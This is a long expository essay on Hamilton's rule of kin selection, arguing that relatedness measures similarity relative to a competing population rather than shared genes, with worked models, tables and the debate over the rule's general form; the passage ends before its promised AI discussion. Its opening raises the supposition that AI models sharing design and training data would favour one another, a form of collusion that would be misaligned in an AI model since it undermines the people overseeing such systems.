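# Relatedness in Hamilton's rule as similarity relative to a population, and what it implies for AI systems

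## Hamilton's rule and the objection from shared genes

Hamilton's rule is a principle of evolutionary biology that gives the conditions under which natural selection favours an organism that helps another to its own disadvantage. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton published it in 1964. The recipients of such help are mostly close relatives, and the rule multiplies the benefit they receive by their relatedness to the helper. Relatedness measures how much more alike two individuals are than is average for the population they compete in. Popular accounts often explain it as the share of genes that two individuals have in common, which cannot be right because any two members of a species have nearly all their genes in common. The difference now matters for AI too, because many AI models share a design and much of their training data, and anyone who takes relatedness for plain resemblance will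 expect such models to favour one another.

A gene is a stretch of DNA that affects some feature of the organism carrying it. Many genes exist in more than one version, called alleles. An allele's frequency is its share of all the copies of that gene in the population. Hamilton used "fitness" to mean the number of offspring an individual raises to adulthood. Natural selection changes allele frequencies because an allele becomes more common when its carriers leave more offspring than the carriers of other versions.

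When biologists speak of a gene "for" helping, they mean an allele whose carriers help more than carriers of the alternative allele do. They don't mean that a single gene builds a helpful animal. In *Twelve Misunderstandings of Kin Selection*, the Oxford zoologist Richard Dawkins (1979) compared the genome to a recipe, in which changing one word may change the cake even though nobody can match each crumb to a word. His example of a gene for altruism is an allele that gives a lioness bad teeth. She chews slowly at a kill, so the rest of the pride eats more. The allele counts as one for altruism because altruism here means an effect, whatever the motive, that gives others more offspring and oneself fewer.

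When would such an allele spread? Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, worked out an answer that biologists now write as

rb > c

where b is the benefit to the recipient, c the cost to the helper and r their relatedness. Hamilton put r at one-half for full siblings, one-quarter for half-siblings, one-eighth for first cousins and 1 for members of a clone, with zero for anyone whose kinship is negligible.

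Suppose an animal gives up one offspring that it would otherwise have raised, and its help allows a full sister to raise three more. Then rb is ½ × 3, or 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, so the helping allele spreads. An animal with two copies of each gene passes a given copy to half of its young, so the offspring the helper gave up would have carried half a copy of the allele on average. The sister has an even chance of having inherited the same copy, and she also passes it to half of her young, so her three extra offspring carry an average of three-quarters of a copy between them, which is more than the half copy lost. If the recipient were a half-sister, rb would be only 0.75. Her three extra offspring would carry three-eighths of a copy, and the allele would become less common.

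Hamilton's own example was the alarm call of a bird. The caller makes itself slightly more conspicuous to the predator, and a neighbour that had noticed nothing escapes a much greater risk. For the call to evolve, the neighbour's gain must average at least twice the caller's loss if the neighbour is a sibling, four times if it is a half-sibling and eight times if it is a cousin. By the same arithmetic, siblings in Hamilton's model rob one another whenever the thief can use at least half of what it takes. Parental care is also a special case, because parent and child are exactly as closely related as full siblings. Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, repeat the story that the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had joked long before that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins.

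Researchers still dispute how general the rule is. Hamilton derived it by assuming that selection is weak, that the effects of genes simply add up, and that costs and benefits do too. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson wrote that the rule almost never holds, and 137 biologists signed a rebuttal the next year. Birch and Okasha think both camps are correct, since they mean different things by b and c. The critics treat b and c as fixed payoffs in a model, while the defenders treat them as average effects estimated statistically across a whole population. On the defenders' reading the rule holds whatever the payoffs are, though perhaps with less predictive power. The argument has continued since, and van Veelen's *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025) offers a way to settle it. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011), robots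 evolved under a genetic system that broke most of Hamilton's assumptions, and his 1964 formula still predicted the outcome accurately.

That dispute is about b and c. Every term in the rule is also measured against a benchmark, though this is less often noticed. In the most recent restatement, *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) define an altruist as an individual that helps more than the population average, and they measure the effect of its behaviour on fitness relative to the same average. The objection from shared genes comes from reading r without such a benchmark.

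### Washburn's objection

In 1978 the American anthropologist Sherwood Washburn attacked the arithmetic of kinship in a passage that Dawkins reprints at length. Washburn wrote that a parent does not share half its genes with its offspring. If both parents carry two copies of the same allele, all their children inherit it, so the figure of one-half applies only to the genes in which the parents differ. He cited a 1975 estimate by the geneticists Mary-Claire King and Allan Wilson that humans and chimpanzees share 99 per cent of their genetic material, and that human races are some fifty times closer to each other than humans are to chimpanzees. People whom a sociobiologist would count as unrelated, he argued, therefore share more than 99 per cent of their genes. He added that it would be easy to build a model in which behaviour depends on the shared 99 per cent and the remaining 1 per cent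 determines trivial traits such as hair form. He concluded that genetics "actually supports the beliefs of the social sciences".

With his figure of 0.99 for r, a helping trait spreads as soon as the benefit exceeds the cost by about one per cent, whoever the recipient is. Selection should then have produced animals that give up nearly everything for any stranger of their own species. The chimpanzee figure implies that humans should be almost as generous to chimpanzees.

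Much of what Washburn said is true, and Dawkins conceded it. Two random members of a species do share the great majority of their genes, and the bare statement that parents and offspring share half of theirs is false. Later genetics has refined the number without changing this point. According to *Human Genomic Variation*, a fact sheet from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, any two people's genomes are about 99.6 per cent identical on average. The more familiar 99.9 per cent counts only differences of a single DNA letter and leaves out places where whole runs of letters are missing, extra or rearranged. The comparison with chimpanzees has changed more. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) reports more divergence between ape species than earlier work had estimated, with between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome failing to line up one-to-one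 with another's. Such percentages depend a good deal on what is counted. Hamilton's one-half for siblings did not change when these figures were revised, which hints that it measures something else.

The usual repairs to the textbook statement do not answer the objection. A common one is to say that r refers to genes "identical by descent", meaning copies of the same gene in a recent common ancestor. Siblings may share 99 per cent of their genes in all, but only half by descent. Hamilton used the phrase himself, and it gives the right numbers for ordinary families. But as Dawkins pointed out, an allele that causes its carriers to help other carriers benefits whether or not the copies come from a recent common ancestor. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press' *Alleles Can Be Shared for a Variety of Reasons*, a note to an evolution textbook, likewise treats common descent as only one of the ways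 two individuals can come to share an allele. The phrase therefore does not explain why the other sharing should not count. Another repair is to say that the rule concerns only rare genes, since a brother has about an even chance of carrying a gene that hardly anyone else carries. Dawkins called this lazy, because Hamilton's reasoning applies at every frequency.

The confusion has persisted. Park (2007), in *Persistent Misunderstandings of Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, examined ten social psychology textbooks and concluded that the theory is among the most widely misunderstood in its field, starting in undergraduate courses. As late as 2022, *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals*, a study of which shooting victims people think a hospital should save, noted that the 50 per cent figure for siblings refers only to the 0.1 per cent of genes that vary between people. It left as an open empirical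 question whether the same principle of gene preservation extends to the 99.9 per cent that everyone has.

For a gene that everyone has, we can answer the question without an experiment. Selection changes how common an allele is relative to other versions of the gene. If the whole population carries the same version, its frequency is already 100 per cent and helping cannot raise it. Washburn could still suppose that virtually every individual carries an allele for helping everybody. Why would that situation not last?

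### Kin altruists and universal altruists

Dawkins took up this case and granted the premise. Suppose nearly the whole population consists of universal altruists (U), which care for any member of the species indiscriminately, and a few mutants or immigrants are kin altruists (K), which care only for close kin. Giving care lowers the giver's own fitness in both types. K spreads until universal altruism is gone, even though almost everyone who receives a U individual's help also carries U. This happens because the recipients of a K individual's help are more likely than average to carry K, while a U individual's help falls on carriers of K and U in proportion to their numbers and so favours neither.

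A small model makes Dawkins's verbal argument exact. In a large, freely mixing population of haploid organisms, which carry one copy of each gene where humans carry two, each individual has one sibling. A child copies its allele from either parent with equal probability, so two siblings copy the same parent half the time. Otherwise they copy different parents, and the sibling's allele is in effect a random draw from the population. If p is the frequency of K, the sibling of a K individual carries K with probability ½ + p/2, and the sibling of a U individual carries K with probability p/2. The difference is ½ for any p.

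Suppose everyone helps once, at cost c to the giver and with benefit b to the recipient. K individuals help their sibling, and U individuals help a random member of the population. Both types bear the same cost c and receive the same average benefit from U individuals, (1 − p)b, so these terms cancel when the types are compared. The remaining difference is in the help they receive from siblings, which averages b(1 + p)/2 for a K individual and bp/2 for a U individual, so K is ahead by b/2. With b = 3 and c = 1, as in the case of the two sisters, the figures are as follows.

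| Frequency of K | Chance that a K individual's sibling is K | Chance that a U individual's sibling is K | Net gain to K | Net gain to U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 0.5% | 3.485 | 1.985 |
| 50% | 75% | 25% | 2.750 | 1.250 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 49.5% | 2.015 | 0.515 |

The lead is 1.5 in each row. The population as a whole does not benefit from the change, because everyone gives one act of help at every stage and the average gain stays at 2. K individuals do better only because their help is distributed differently, which leaves U individuals without it.

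Universal altruism does worse still against individuals that help nobody. In a population of U individuals and non-helpers, everyone has the same chance of receiving help but only U individuals bear the cost, so they do worse than non-helpers by exactly c, whether U is rare or carried by 99 per cent of the population. With the same figures, a lone non-helper among universal altruists gains 3 while each of them gains 2. Its descendants multiply until nobody helps and everyone gains 0, although every member would have been better off if the U allele had survived. In Hamilton's rule, r between a U individual and a random member of the population is zero, however much of their genomes they share, so no benefit is large enough to make up for the cost.

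Kin altruists can also lose to non-helpers. Among siblings, a K individual receives b/2 more than a non-helper but gives up c, so K beats non-helping only if b/2 > c, which is Hamilton's condition with r = 1/2. If b were 1.5 and c were 1, K would still drive out U, but non-helpers would then drive out K. Dawkins's contest compares only two kinds of altruism, so it doesn't settle whether either survives. It also depends on variation, since a population would stay universally altruistic for as long as it had no K individuals or non-helpers. The argument is that such a population is unstable, not that it could never exist.

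The table also shows that kin selection is not limited to rare genes. The idea that it is comes from a reasonable argument. If selection favours helping siblings, the allele for it should eventually spread to everybody. A stranger is then as sure to carry the allele as a brother is, so the allele's spread would seem to remove the advantage of helping kin rather than strangers.

Dawkins replied that this would require genes "to play God". An allele for kin altruism produces a crude habit, such as feeding whatever squawks in one's own nest, regardless of where its copies are in the population. When the allele becomes universal, so does the habit. The last row of the table shows how a mutant that fed strangers instead would then fare among kin altruists. At 99 per cent K, the few remaining U individuals still send 99 per cent of their help to carriers of the rival allele, while a K individual's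 help reaches a U individual only one time in two hundred. Because siblings tend to carry the same allele, a U individual's sibling is a kin altruist only about half the time, so the U individual misses out on help that nearly everyone else gets. Its penalty is b/2, the same as when K was rare. Dawkins thought this argument was the closest he could come, without mathematics, to Hamilton's result that selection favours altruism towards close relatives over universal altruism at all frequencies.

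### Clones

Hamilton gave clonal individuals an r of 1, so selection should favor any help between them whose benefit exceeds its cost. He observed that selection would not oppose even a transfer in which one clone loses exactly as much as another gains. Some races of lizards reproduce without males, and all the members of each race appear to be identical descendants of one mutant female. Someone relying on the table of relatedness would predict that such a race lives in perfect harmony.

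Dawkins saw no reason to expect it. The founding female came from an ordinary sexual population, and she had whatever genes for social behaviour that population had, with nothing special in the way of altruism. Her descendants have simply gone on copying them. To get clone-wide altruism there would have to be a new mutation, and the carriers of a new mutation are by definition a new clone inside the old one. If they help every lizard in the race, the unmutated lizards enjoy the benefit without paying for it, and the altruistic sub-clone must shrink. This is the U individual's predicament once more, even though the two sub-clones may be identical at every other place in the genome. The mutation could succeed if it came with a rule that steered help towards its own carriers, for instance a rule to care for whoever lives in the same nest. But then the result would be a race of lizards that each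 look after their nestmates, which is ordinary kin altruism. (Dawkins begged pedants not to remind him that lizards have no nests.)

The nine-banded armadillo reproduces sexually, and each of its litters consists of identical quadruplets. Sexual reproduction shuffles the alleles in every generation, so in some litters all four members carry an allele for helping their fellow quadruplets, and in others none do. The help then goes only to carriers of the allele. Dawkins did expect altruism among these clones, though in 1979 he knew of no good evidence for or against it.

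He had better evidence from aphids. The Japanese entomologist Shigeyuki Aoki had described two kinds of female in *Colophina clematis*, both born asexually to the same kind of mother. One is a normal aphid that sucks sap from plants. The other never matures or reproduces. It has enlarged forelegs and a beak too short to feed well on plants, and Aoki showed that it attacks and kills large insects. He took these females to be a sterile caste of soldiers protecting their reproductive sisters. Oddly, he also thought they were a serious problem for Hamilton's theory. The best-known sterile castes, those of ants, bees and wasps, occur in insects whose system of inheritance makes sisters unusually close kin, and aphids do not have that system.

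Dawkins drew the opposite lesson. Between their asexual generations, these aphids have winged generations that mate and disperse. This spreads alleles for and against producing soldiers across the population, so some clones have soldiers and rival clones do not. A soldier that dies childless saves clone mates that carry the same allele, and they gain at the expense of clones that lack it. Dawkins thought it best to regard the soldiers and the breeders as parts of a single body, and wrote that if a soldier aphid sacrifices her own reproduction, "so does my big toe".

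The lizards and the aphids are both genetic copies of their neighbours, but they have different rivals. An aphid's rivals include other clones, which may lack the allele for soldiers, so two clone mates are alike relative to their rivals. A lizard with a new mutation for helping everyone competes only with the rest of its own race, and a randomly chosen beneficiary is no more likely than any of those rivals to carry the mutation. Hamilton's figure of 1 for clones is right for the aphids but misleading for the lizards. Any formula for relatedness therefore has to specify the population against which similarity is measured.

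## Calculating relatedness as a difference from the average

Hamilton's 1964 papers gave only a rough account of how to measure relatedness. According to Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, Hamilton established the correct measure in 1970 using an equation that George Price had just published. The equation compares individuals with the average of their population, so calculating relatedness, r, involves that average.

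### From Price's equation to Hamilton's rule

Take a large population of haploid organisms again. Let x be 1 for an individual that carries the helping allele and 0 for one that does not, so that the average of x is the allele's frequency, p. Let w be the number of copies of its gene that an individual passes to the next generation, and w̄ the average of w. Carriers pass on only the helping allele and non-carriers never do, so the allele's new frequency is the average of w times x, divided by w̄. If Δp is the change in frequency, it follows that

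w̄ Δp = average of (w × x) − w̄p = Cov(w, x)

Cov is the covariance, the average product of two quantities' deviations from their own means. It is positive here if carriers are fitter than average. Price's full equation has a second term for genes that change between parent and offspring, for instance by mutation. We can set that term to zero.

The next step is to specify what fitness depends on. Give each individual one partner from the same population, and let y be 1 or 0 according to the partner's allele. Then

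w = w₀ − cx + by

where w₀ is a baseline that everyone shares, c is what carriers pay for helping, and b is what anyone with a helpful partner gains. Putting this into Price's equation gives

w̄ Δp = −c Var(x) + b Cov(x, y)

where Var(x), the variance of x, is its covariance with itself. The baseline has dropped out because it is the same for everyone and never deviates from its average. If we now define

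r = Cov(x, y) / Var(x)

the equation becomes

w̄ Δp = (rb − c) Var(x)

A variance is never negative, so whenever the population contains both alleles the helping allele spreads if rb exceeds c, which is Hamilton's rule.

Suppose that half the population carries the allele, baseline fitness is 2, b is 3, c is 1 and partners are siblings. Three-quarters of carriers have a sibling who is also a carrier and pass on 4 copies, while the rest pass on 1, so carriers average 3.25. Non-carriers average 2.75, so the allele's frequency rises from 50 to about 54.2 per cent in one generation. The equation gives the same answer, since (½ × 3 − 1) × 0.25 is 0.125, and dividing by the average fitness of 3 gives a rise of about 4.2 percentage points. If partners were strangers, the frequency would fall to about 41.7 per cent. If the allele for helping siblings started at 99 per cent, it would still rise, but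 only to about 99.12 per cent, because the variance would be tiny.

### Three ways to write r

A covariance divided by a variance is the slope of a regression line, the straight line that best predicts one quantity from another. Here, r is the slope of the line that predicts a partner's allele from the individual's own. CSHL Press' *Hamilton's Rule*, another note to the Cold Spring Harbor textbook, gives the partner's expected value as the population average plus r times the individual's own deviation from that average. Frank likewise describes r as the number that converts the actor's deviation into the recipient's.

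Biologists often write this as a formula about frequencies. Pizzari and Foster (2008), in *Sperm Sociality*, a review of cooperation among sperm cells, give it as

r = (pR − p) / (pA − p)

where pA is the frequency of the allele in the actors, pR its frequency in the recipients and p its frequency in the population. It's easy to check that this is the same r. Only carriers help, so pA is 1, and pR is the share of carriers' partners that carry the allele too. The average of x times y is then p × pR, which makes the covariance p × pR − p². The variance is p − p². Dividing one by the other and cancelling p leaves (pR − p)/(1 − p). In organisms with two copies of each gene, an actor may carry only one copy of the allele, and pA is then less than 1. The formula still holds if we count each individual in proportion to the help it gives.

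There is a simpler version for a single-copy allele. Let s be the chance that a non-carrier's partner carries the allele. Carriers make up a share p of the population and non-carriers the rest, so the partners' overall frequency, which is also p, equals p × pR + (1 − p) × s. Subtracting this from pR leaves (1 − p)(pR − s), and dividing by 1 − p gives

r = pR − s

Relatedness, r, is the chance that my partner carries the allele if I do, minus the chance that they carry it if I do not.

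Siblings have a relatedness of one-half at any allele frequency. When half the population carries the allele, a carrier's sibling has it with probability 0.75, and (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) is 0.5. When 99 per cent carry it, the sibling's probability is 0.995, and (0.995 − 0.99)/(1 − 0.99) is also 0.5. The sibling is then only half a percentage point more likely than a stranger to carry the allele, but this is half the maximum possible difference of one percentage point.

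| Partner of a carrier | Chance of carrying the allele when 50% do | Chance when 99% do | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Full sibling | 75% | 99.5% | 1/2 |
| Half-sibling | 62.5% | 99.25% | 1/4 |
| First cousin | 56.25% | 99.125% | 1/8 |
| Stranger | 50% | 99% | 0 |

Washburn's objection amounts to using the values in the third column as r. The figures there correctly show how alike the partners are in absolute terms, but strangers are nearly as alike.

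### Fixed traits and small populations

If every member of the population carries the allele, pR, pA and p are all 1, and the formula gives 0/0. Dividing the covariance by the variance also gives 0/0. The conditional version fails too, because there are no non-carriers whose partners we could count. Taking the limit as the allele nears 100 per cent does not give a single value for r, because r stays at one-half for siblings and zero for strangers.

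Price's equation still gives a definite answer. Both of its terms are zero, so Δp is zero, as it must be for an allele that is already universal. Relatedness for this trait becomes defined again only when a mutation or an immigrant introduces an alternative allele.

The assumption of a large population also matters. Suppose that m individuals out of N carry the allele and that each individual's partner is a random other member. A carrier is not its own partner, so its chance of meeting another carrier is (m − 1)/(N − 1). For a non-carrier the chance is m/(N − 1). The difference is

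r = −1/(N − 1)

whatever m is, provided that both alleles are present. In a population of 1,001 this is −0.001, which hardly matters. In a population of eleven it is −0.1, and in a population of two it is −1. Average relatedness comes to exactly zero once we include each individual's relatedness of 1 to itself, so a population whose members are all positively related to one another is impossible if that same population supplies the average.

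Pizzari and Foster calculate r for two honeybee queens in one colony, which are typically half-sisters. One queen carries a rare allele in one of her two copies of the gene, so pA is 0.5. The other has a one-in-four chance of also carrying one copy, so pR is 0.125. The allele's frequency in the whole bee population is close to zero, so r measured against that average is about 0.25. The average of the two queens alone is 0.3125, and r measured against that is (0.125 − 0.3125)/(0.5 − 0.3125), or −1. The value of r relevant to the queens' behaviour depends on whom they compete with.

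### Common descent

The formula also explains why Hamilton could get the right numbers by counting only the genes that relatives inherit from a common ancestor, although it was unclear why other shared genes could be ignored. Two copies of a gene are identical in state if they are the same allele, whatever their origin. They are identical by descent if they also come from one ancestral copy, when ancestry is traced back only to a chosen starting point.

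Let f be the chance that two partners' copies are identical by descent. If they are, a carrier's partner certainly carries the allele. If they are not, the partner's copy is in effect a random draw from the population and matches with probability p. Altogether

pR = f + (1 − f)p

Subtracting p from pR leaves f(1 − p), and dividing by 1 − p leaves f, so relatedness equals the chance of identity by descent. pR also includes matches between relatives whose genes are not identical by descent, but these relatives match only as often as strangers do, so subtracting the average removes them.

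For organisms with two copies of each gene, the CSHL Press derivation uses two probabilities of identity by descent: F, for the two copies within one individual, and F_N, for one copy from the individual and one from its neighbour. Relatedness, the ratio of covariance to variance, is then 2F_N/(1 + F). Full siblings whose parents are unrelated have F_N = 1/4 and F = 0, which gives the familiar relatedness of 1/2.

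All this assumes that copies not identical by descent are random draws, but they need not be. Suppose one individual in ten carries a helping allele and carriers tend to settle near one another, perhaps because the allele also affects which habitat they prefer. If 40 per cent of a carrier's neighbours are carriers, r is (0.4 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or one-third, even if no two neighbours share a recent ancestor. In a 1975 essay that Frank quotes at length, Hamilton called kinship "just one way of getting positive regression". Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, lists others, including microbes passing genes directly to their neighbours and "greenbeard" genes, which give their carriers a visible mark and make them favour others with the mark.

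### One gene or the whole genome

The x and y in the derivation refer only to the single gene that affects helping. Pizzari and Foster therefore say that researchers should always measure relatedness at the gene or genes that drive the behaviour, and that averages across the genome are only a proxy.

The proxy works well for ordinary relatives, because siblings have the same 50% chance of sharing a parent's copy at almost every gene. *The basics of kin selection theory*, an introductory text, adds that the pedigree value stays accurate only if selection is weak enough. The proxy can fail badly for greenbeards and mobile genes, since two microbes may differ nearly everywhere in their genomes and still share the gene for cooperating because one has just transferred it to the other. It fails in the opposite direction for Dawkins's all-female lizards, whose genomes are almost identical but whose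 r is zero at a new gene for helping everyone.

Many behaviours depend on more than one gene. For these, the derivation uses a score that combines all the genes affecting the trait, and r is the regression of the partner's score on the individual's own. The score still excludes genes that don't affect the trait.

### Estimates from DNA

Field biologists seldom know which genes affect helping, so they estimate relatedness from matches at a set of DNA markers, places in the genome where individuals vary. David Queller and Keith Goodnight published a widely used method in 1989 that applies the frequency formula to many markers. It sums pR − p over all the markers and divides by the sum of pA − p. If two haploid individuals share an allele that occurs in 1 per cent of the population, that marker adds 0.99 to both sums. Sharing an allele that occurs in 99 per cent adds only 0.01, so a match on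 a common allele has little effect on the estimate.

The value of p usually comes from the sample itself, so estimates of relatedness depend on who else is in the sample. Bruce Weir and Jérôme Goudet worked out the consequences in 2017, treating a pair's relatedness as its similarity compared with that of the other pairs. Relatedness calculated from a pedigree is also relative. Doug Speed and David Balding noted in a 2015 review that it changes with the pedigree available, since somebody has to decide where the family tree begins.

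*Systematic bias in malaria parasite relatedness estimation* (Mehra, Neafsey and colleagues, 2025) measures how much calculating relatedness against a sample average biases the estimates for an organism that inbreeds heavily. Malaria parasites are haploid for most of their lives and mix their genes when they mate, so epidemiologists use relatedness to trace how infections spread. The standard calculation requires the rate at which two parasites match at a marker when they have no recent common ancestor there. Nobody can observe this rate, so researchers substitute the rate at which any two parasites in the sample match. Some of those pairs match because they have a recent common ancestor, which makes the substitute too high and the estimates of relatedness too low.

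A small example in the paper has 38 parasites, 17 with one allele and 21 with the other. Of all possible pairings, 50.6 per cent match. But 19.1 per cent of all pairings match through common descent, and the match rate among the rest is 38.9 per cent. If two parasites matched at 75 per cent of markers like this one, their relatedness would be (0.75 − 0.506)/(1 − 0.506), or 0.49, with the sample's rate as the zero point. It would be 0.59 with the corrected rate of 38.9 per cent.

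Mehra and colleagues call the lower kind of estimate relative and the higher kind absolute. Over successive generations of inbreeding, their simulated siblings' relative relatedness stayed close to 0.5, while their absolute relatedness rose above 0.5. For real parasites, taken from 278 infections in Guyana between 2016 and 2020, the team approximated absolute relatedness with a second method, which looks for long runs of neighbouring markers that parasites inherit together and so relies less on the sample's frequencies. The average pair scored 30.4 per cent by this method. The standard method gave zero to pairs below roughly that level, because it does not allow negative values. When the team added 28 parasites from Colombia, the sample's frequencies became a blend of two populations, and the standard method had several cut-off points for zero instead of one.

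The paper leaves the choice between the two measures to the researcher. Either can be useful for tracing infections, but Hamilton's rule needs the relative one. If we put the absolute figure for Guyana into the rule, it would predict that an allele for helping a random parasite spreads whenever the benefit is more than about 3.3 times the cost. But a random parasite carries the allele at the average rate, so r is zero and the allele would decline. Using the absolute figure would repeat Washburn's mistake with better data. The average would have to come from the parasites that compete, and a sample of patients may not represent them.

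### The dispute over the general form

The derivation assumed that costs and benefits add up. David Queller removed that assumption in *A general model for kin selection* (1992) by changing what b and c mean. Given x, y and w for every individual in any population, b and c become the values that, together with w₀, make w₀ − cx + by the best least-squares fit to w. Least squares ensures that the differences between w and its fitted values have no covariance with x. These differences therefore add nothing to Cov(w, x), and w̄ Δp = (rb − c) Var(x) is exactly true of any data.

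Critics object that the rule predicts nothing because it cannot fail. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, points out that researchers must already know how the allele's frequency changed before they can calculate b and c. Birch compares the rule to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election by winning more than 269 electoral votes, which is correct but can't be used to forecast the result.

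The regression's b and c also need not be causal effects. In 2013 Benjamin Allen, Martin Nowak and E. O. Wilson imagined a "hanger-on" trait that makes its carriers seek out individuals of high fitness but has no effect on anyone's fitness. Because successful individuals tend to have hangers-on as partners, the regression gives a positive benefit. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule*, calculated the cost of a social action from a hypothetical experiment and found that it differed from the regression cost.

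A hypothetical example shows how much the numbers can change. Suppose that siblings are paired, so r is one-half throughout, and that carriers of an allele help to build a shelter. Building costs each builder 1. The shelter stands only if both partners build, and it is then worth 1.6 to each.

| Frequency of builders | Chance that a builder's sibling builds | Regression b | Regression c | rb − c | Change in frequency |
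|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.5% | 0.54 | 0.46 | −0.19 | Falls |
| 25% | 62.5% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | None |
| 50% | 75% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Rises |
| 99% | 99.5% | 1.06 | −0.06 | 0.59 | Rises |

The general rule is right in every row of the table. But its b doubles and its c becomes negative, although building always has a cost of 1 and a finished shelter is always worth 1.6. Someone who measured b and c when 50 per cent of the population build, and assumed that they were constant, would wrongly expect a rare builder allele to spread. The regression cost also differs from what an experiment would find. If we turned a random member of the population into a builder when only 1 per cent build, it would lose 0.98 on average, but the regression cost in the table is 0.46.

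*The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, Matthijs van Veelen's paper of 2025, deals with such cases by adding terms. Where part of the benefit depends on both partners, the condition becomes

r₀₁b₀₁ + r₁₁b₁₁ > c

Here r₀₁ is ordinary relatedness and b₀₁ is the ordinary benefit. The interaction benefit b₁₁ arises only when both partners carry the allele, and its coefficient r₁₁ is r + (1 − r)p. For a single-copy allele, r₁₁ equals pR, the chance that a carrier's partner is also a carrier. The shelter has no ordinary benefit, so builders spread when 1.6 × pR exceeds 1. The benefit of 1.6 and the cost of 1 stay constant.

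Absolute similarity therefore matters for this kind of benefit. Builders could do well even among strangers, for whom pR is p, once more than 62.5 per cent of the population builds. The argument from shared genes still fails, because above that level building benefits the builder itself on average and so is no longer a sacrifice. A builder gains nothing by aiding a stranger who happens to carry the allele.

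Defenders of the standard rule have several answers. Frank had already complained, in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), that critics seldom separate the exact equation from the simplified forms that researchers derive from it. One of the three referees whose reports appeared with *The general version of Hamilton's rule* made a similar argument and rejected the paper's whole approach. The referee argued that the coefficients are exact by definition, and that the rule is not a linear approximation just because they match the slope of a fitted straight line, so it needs no extra terms.

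In his published reply, van Veelen does not dispute that the standard rule is exact, but he argues that many other rules are just as exact. For example, we could drop the partner from the regression and say that a trait spreads if its net cost to the carrier is below zero. In the sibling example with b = 3 and c = 1, the net cost is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the trait spreads. Nobody describes altruism this way, because it hides the fact that the gain comes through relatives. He argues that, by the same reasoning, we should not use the standard rule where partners' effects interact. Another referee agreed, and observed that supporters of the regression form regard b and c as descriptions of one particular population, and that problems arise when they use these values to make predictions or causal claims.

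Birch accepts most of the criticism but keeps the rule as a way of sorting explanations. If a trait spreads even though it lowers its carriers' own reproduction, then either rb is positive or something other than selection is responsible, such as chance or migration. A biologist who finds that r is positive still has to explain why, for instance by limited dispersal or kin recognition. For predictions, Birch recommends an approximate version that holds when selection is weak. Wild and West, working in that tradition, assume in advance that social behaviour causes the differences in fitness. They use the regression only to model the assumed effect, and let its coefficients vary with the population's average behaviour. In their model of cooperation between pairs, half of any joint benefit is credited to the actor and half to the recipient when selection is weak.

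I think the two sides agree more about relatedness than about the rest, since van Veelen's r₀₁ is the same ratio of covariance to variance that his opponents use.

The practical disagreement is over what to test. In *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (2018) van Veelen showed that observations can contradict the rule if researchers define b and c by what would happen if an individual acted differently, but not if they use regression values. He has since said that all twelve studies in a 2014 review of explicit tests overlooked this, and that field biologists should find out how fitness depends on both partners' behaviour. One referee doubted that anyone could estimate the many terms this would require in the wild. Biologists rarely measure even the three quantities in Hamilton's rule. They mostly check whether animals help more where relatedness is higher, and van Veelen agrees that his argument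 may have little effect on that comparison.

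## Which population supplies the average

Comparing animals' relatedness with how much they help each other can mislead if the relatives are also rivals. For example, the two half-sister honeybee queens have a relatedness of 0.25 in the whole bee population but −1 within their colony. From the positive figure, one would expect some restraint between them, yet they fight until one is dead. Pizzari and Foster attribute the duel to the colony needing only one queen. Each queen competes with the other queen in her hive, and queens in other hives don't affect the outcome, so the negative figure is the relevant one.

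It follows from the accounting behind Hamilton's rule that the choice of population has to depend on who loses when somebody else gains. Biologists cannot simply pick whichever population predicts the behaviour they have already seen.

### Where the extra offspring go

*The Central Concepts of Inclusive Fitness* (Taylor and Day, 2002) shows why the ordinary formula subtracts an average. Helping changes both the number of copies of the helping allele and the total number of copies of the gene, and the allele spreads only if its share of the total goes up.

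Suppose a haploid population passes on 1,000 copies of a gene, 500 of them the helping allele. A carrier gives up one offspring so that a sibling can raise three more. The sibling is a carrier with probability 0.75, so the three offspring hold 2.25 helping copies on average, while the offspring given up would have held one. That leaves 501.25 helping copies out of 1,002, or about 50.02 per cent. If the recipient is a stranger, the three offspring hold only 1.5 helping copies on average, which leaves 500.5 out of 1,002. The allele has gained copies, but its share has fallen to about 49.95 per cent. Someone who counts copies but ignores the total will conclude, as Washburn did, that selection favours helping strangers.

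Few populations can go on growing, because food and space run out. If the habitat supports only 1,000 offspring, the two extra ones must displace two others. When the displaced offspring are a random sample of the population, one of the two carries the helping allele on average, and the allele's share stays at 50.02 per cent. Subtracting the population average is therefore right if the whole population bears the loss. But suppose that the siblings' families live on one patch of ground and the displaced offspring are as likely to be carriers as a sibling is. They then take 1.5 helping copies with them on average, which leaves 499.75 copies among 1,000 offspring. The allele declines, although the benefit, the cost and the kinship between helper and recipient are unchanged.

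### Effective relatedness

Krupp, in *How to distinguish altruism from spite (and why we should bother)* (2013), works this out in general. He separates the primary effects of an act, which fall on the actor and on the individuals it helps or harms directly, from the secondary effects on whoever gains or loses places as a result. The primary effects of helping are −c and b, so help adds b − c offspring. In a population of fixed size, these displace the same number of competitors. If R is the average relatedness of those competitors to the helper, the allele spreads when

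rb − c − (b − c)R > 0

Putting the terms in b on one side and those in c on the other gives (r − R)b > (1 − R)c. Dividing by 1 − R, which is positive unless all the competitors are clones of the helper, gives

b × (r − R) / (1 − R) > c

This is Hamilton's rule with the effective relatedness, (r − R)/(1 − R), in place of r. Krupp took the step from David Queller, who had proposed in 1994 that biologists measure relatedness against the local competitive neighbourhood. Queller argued that Hamilton's rule stays correct under local competition as long as r has the right zero point.

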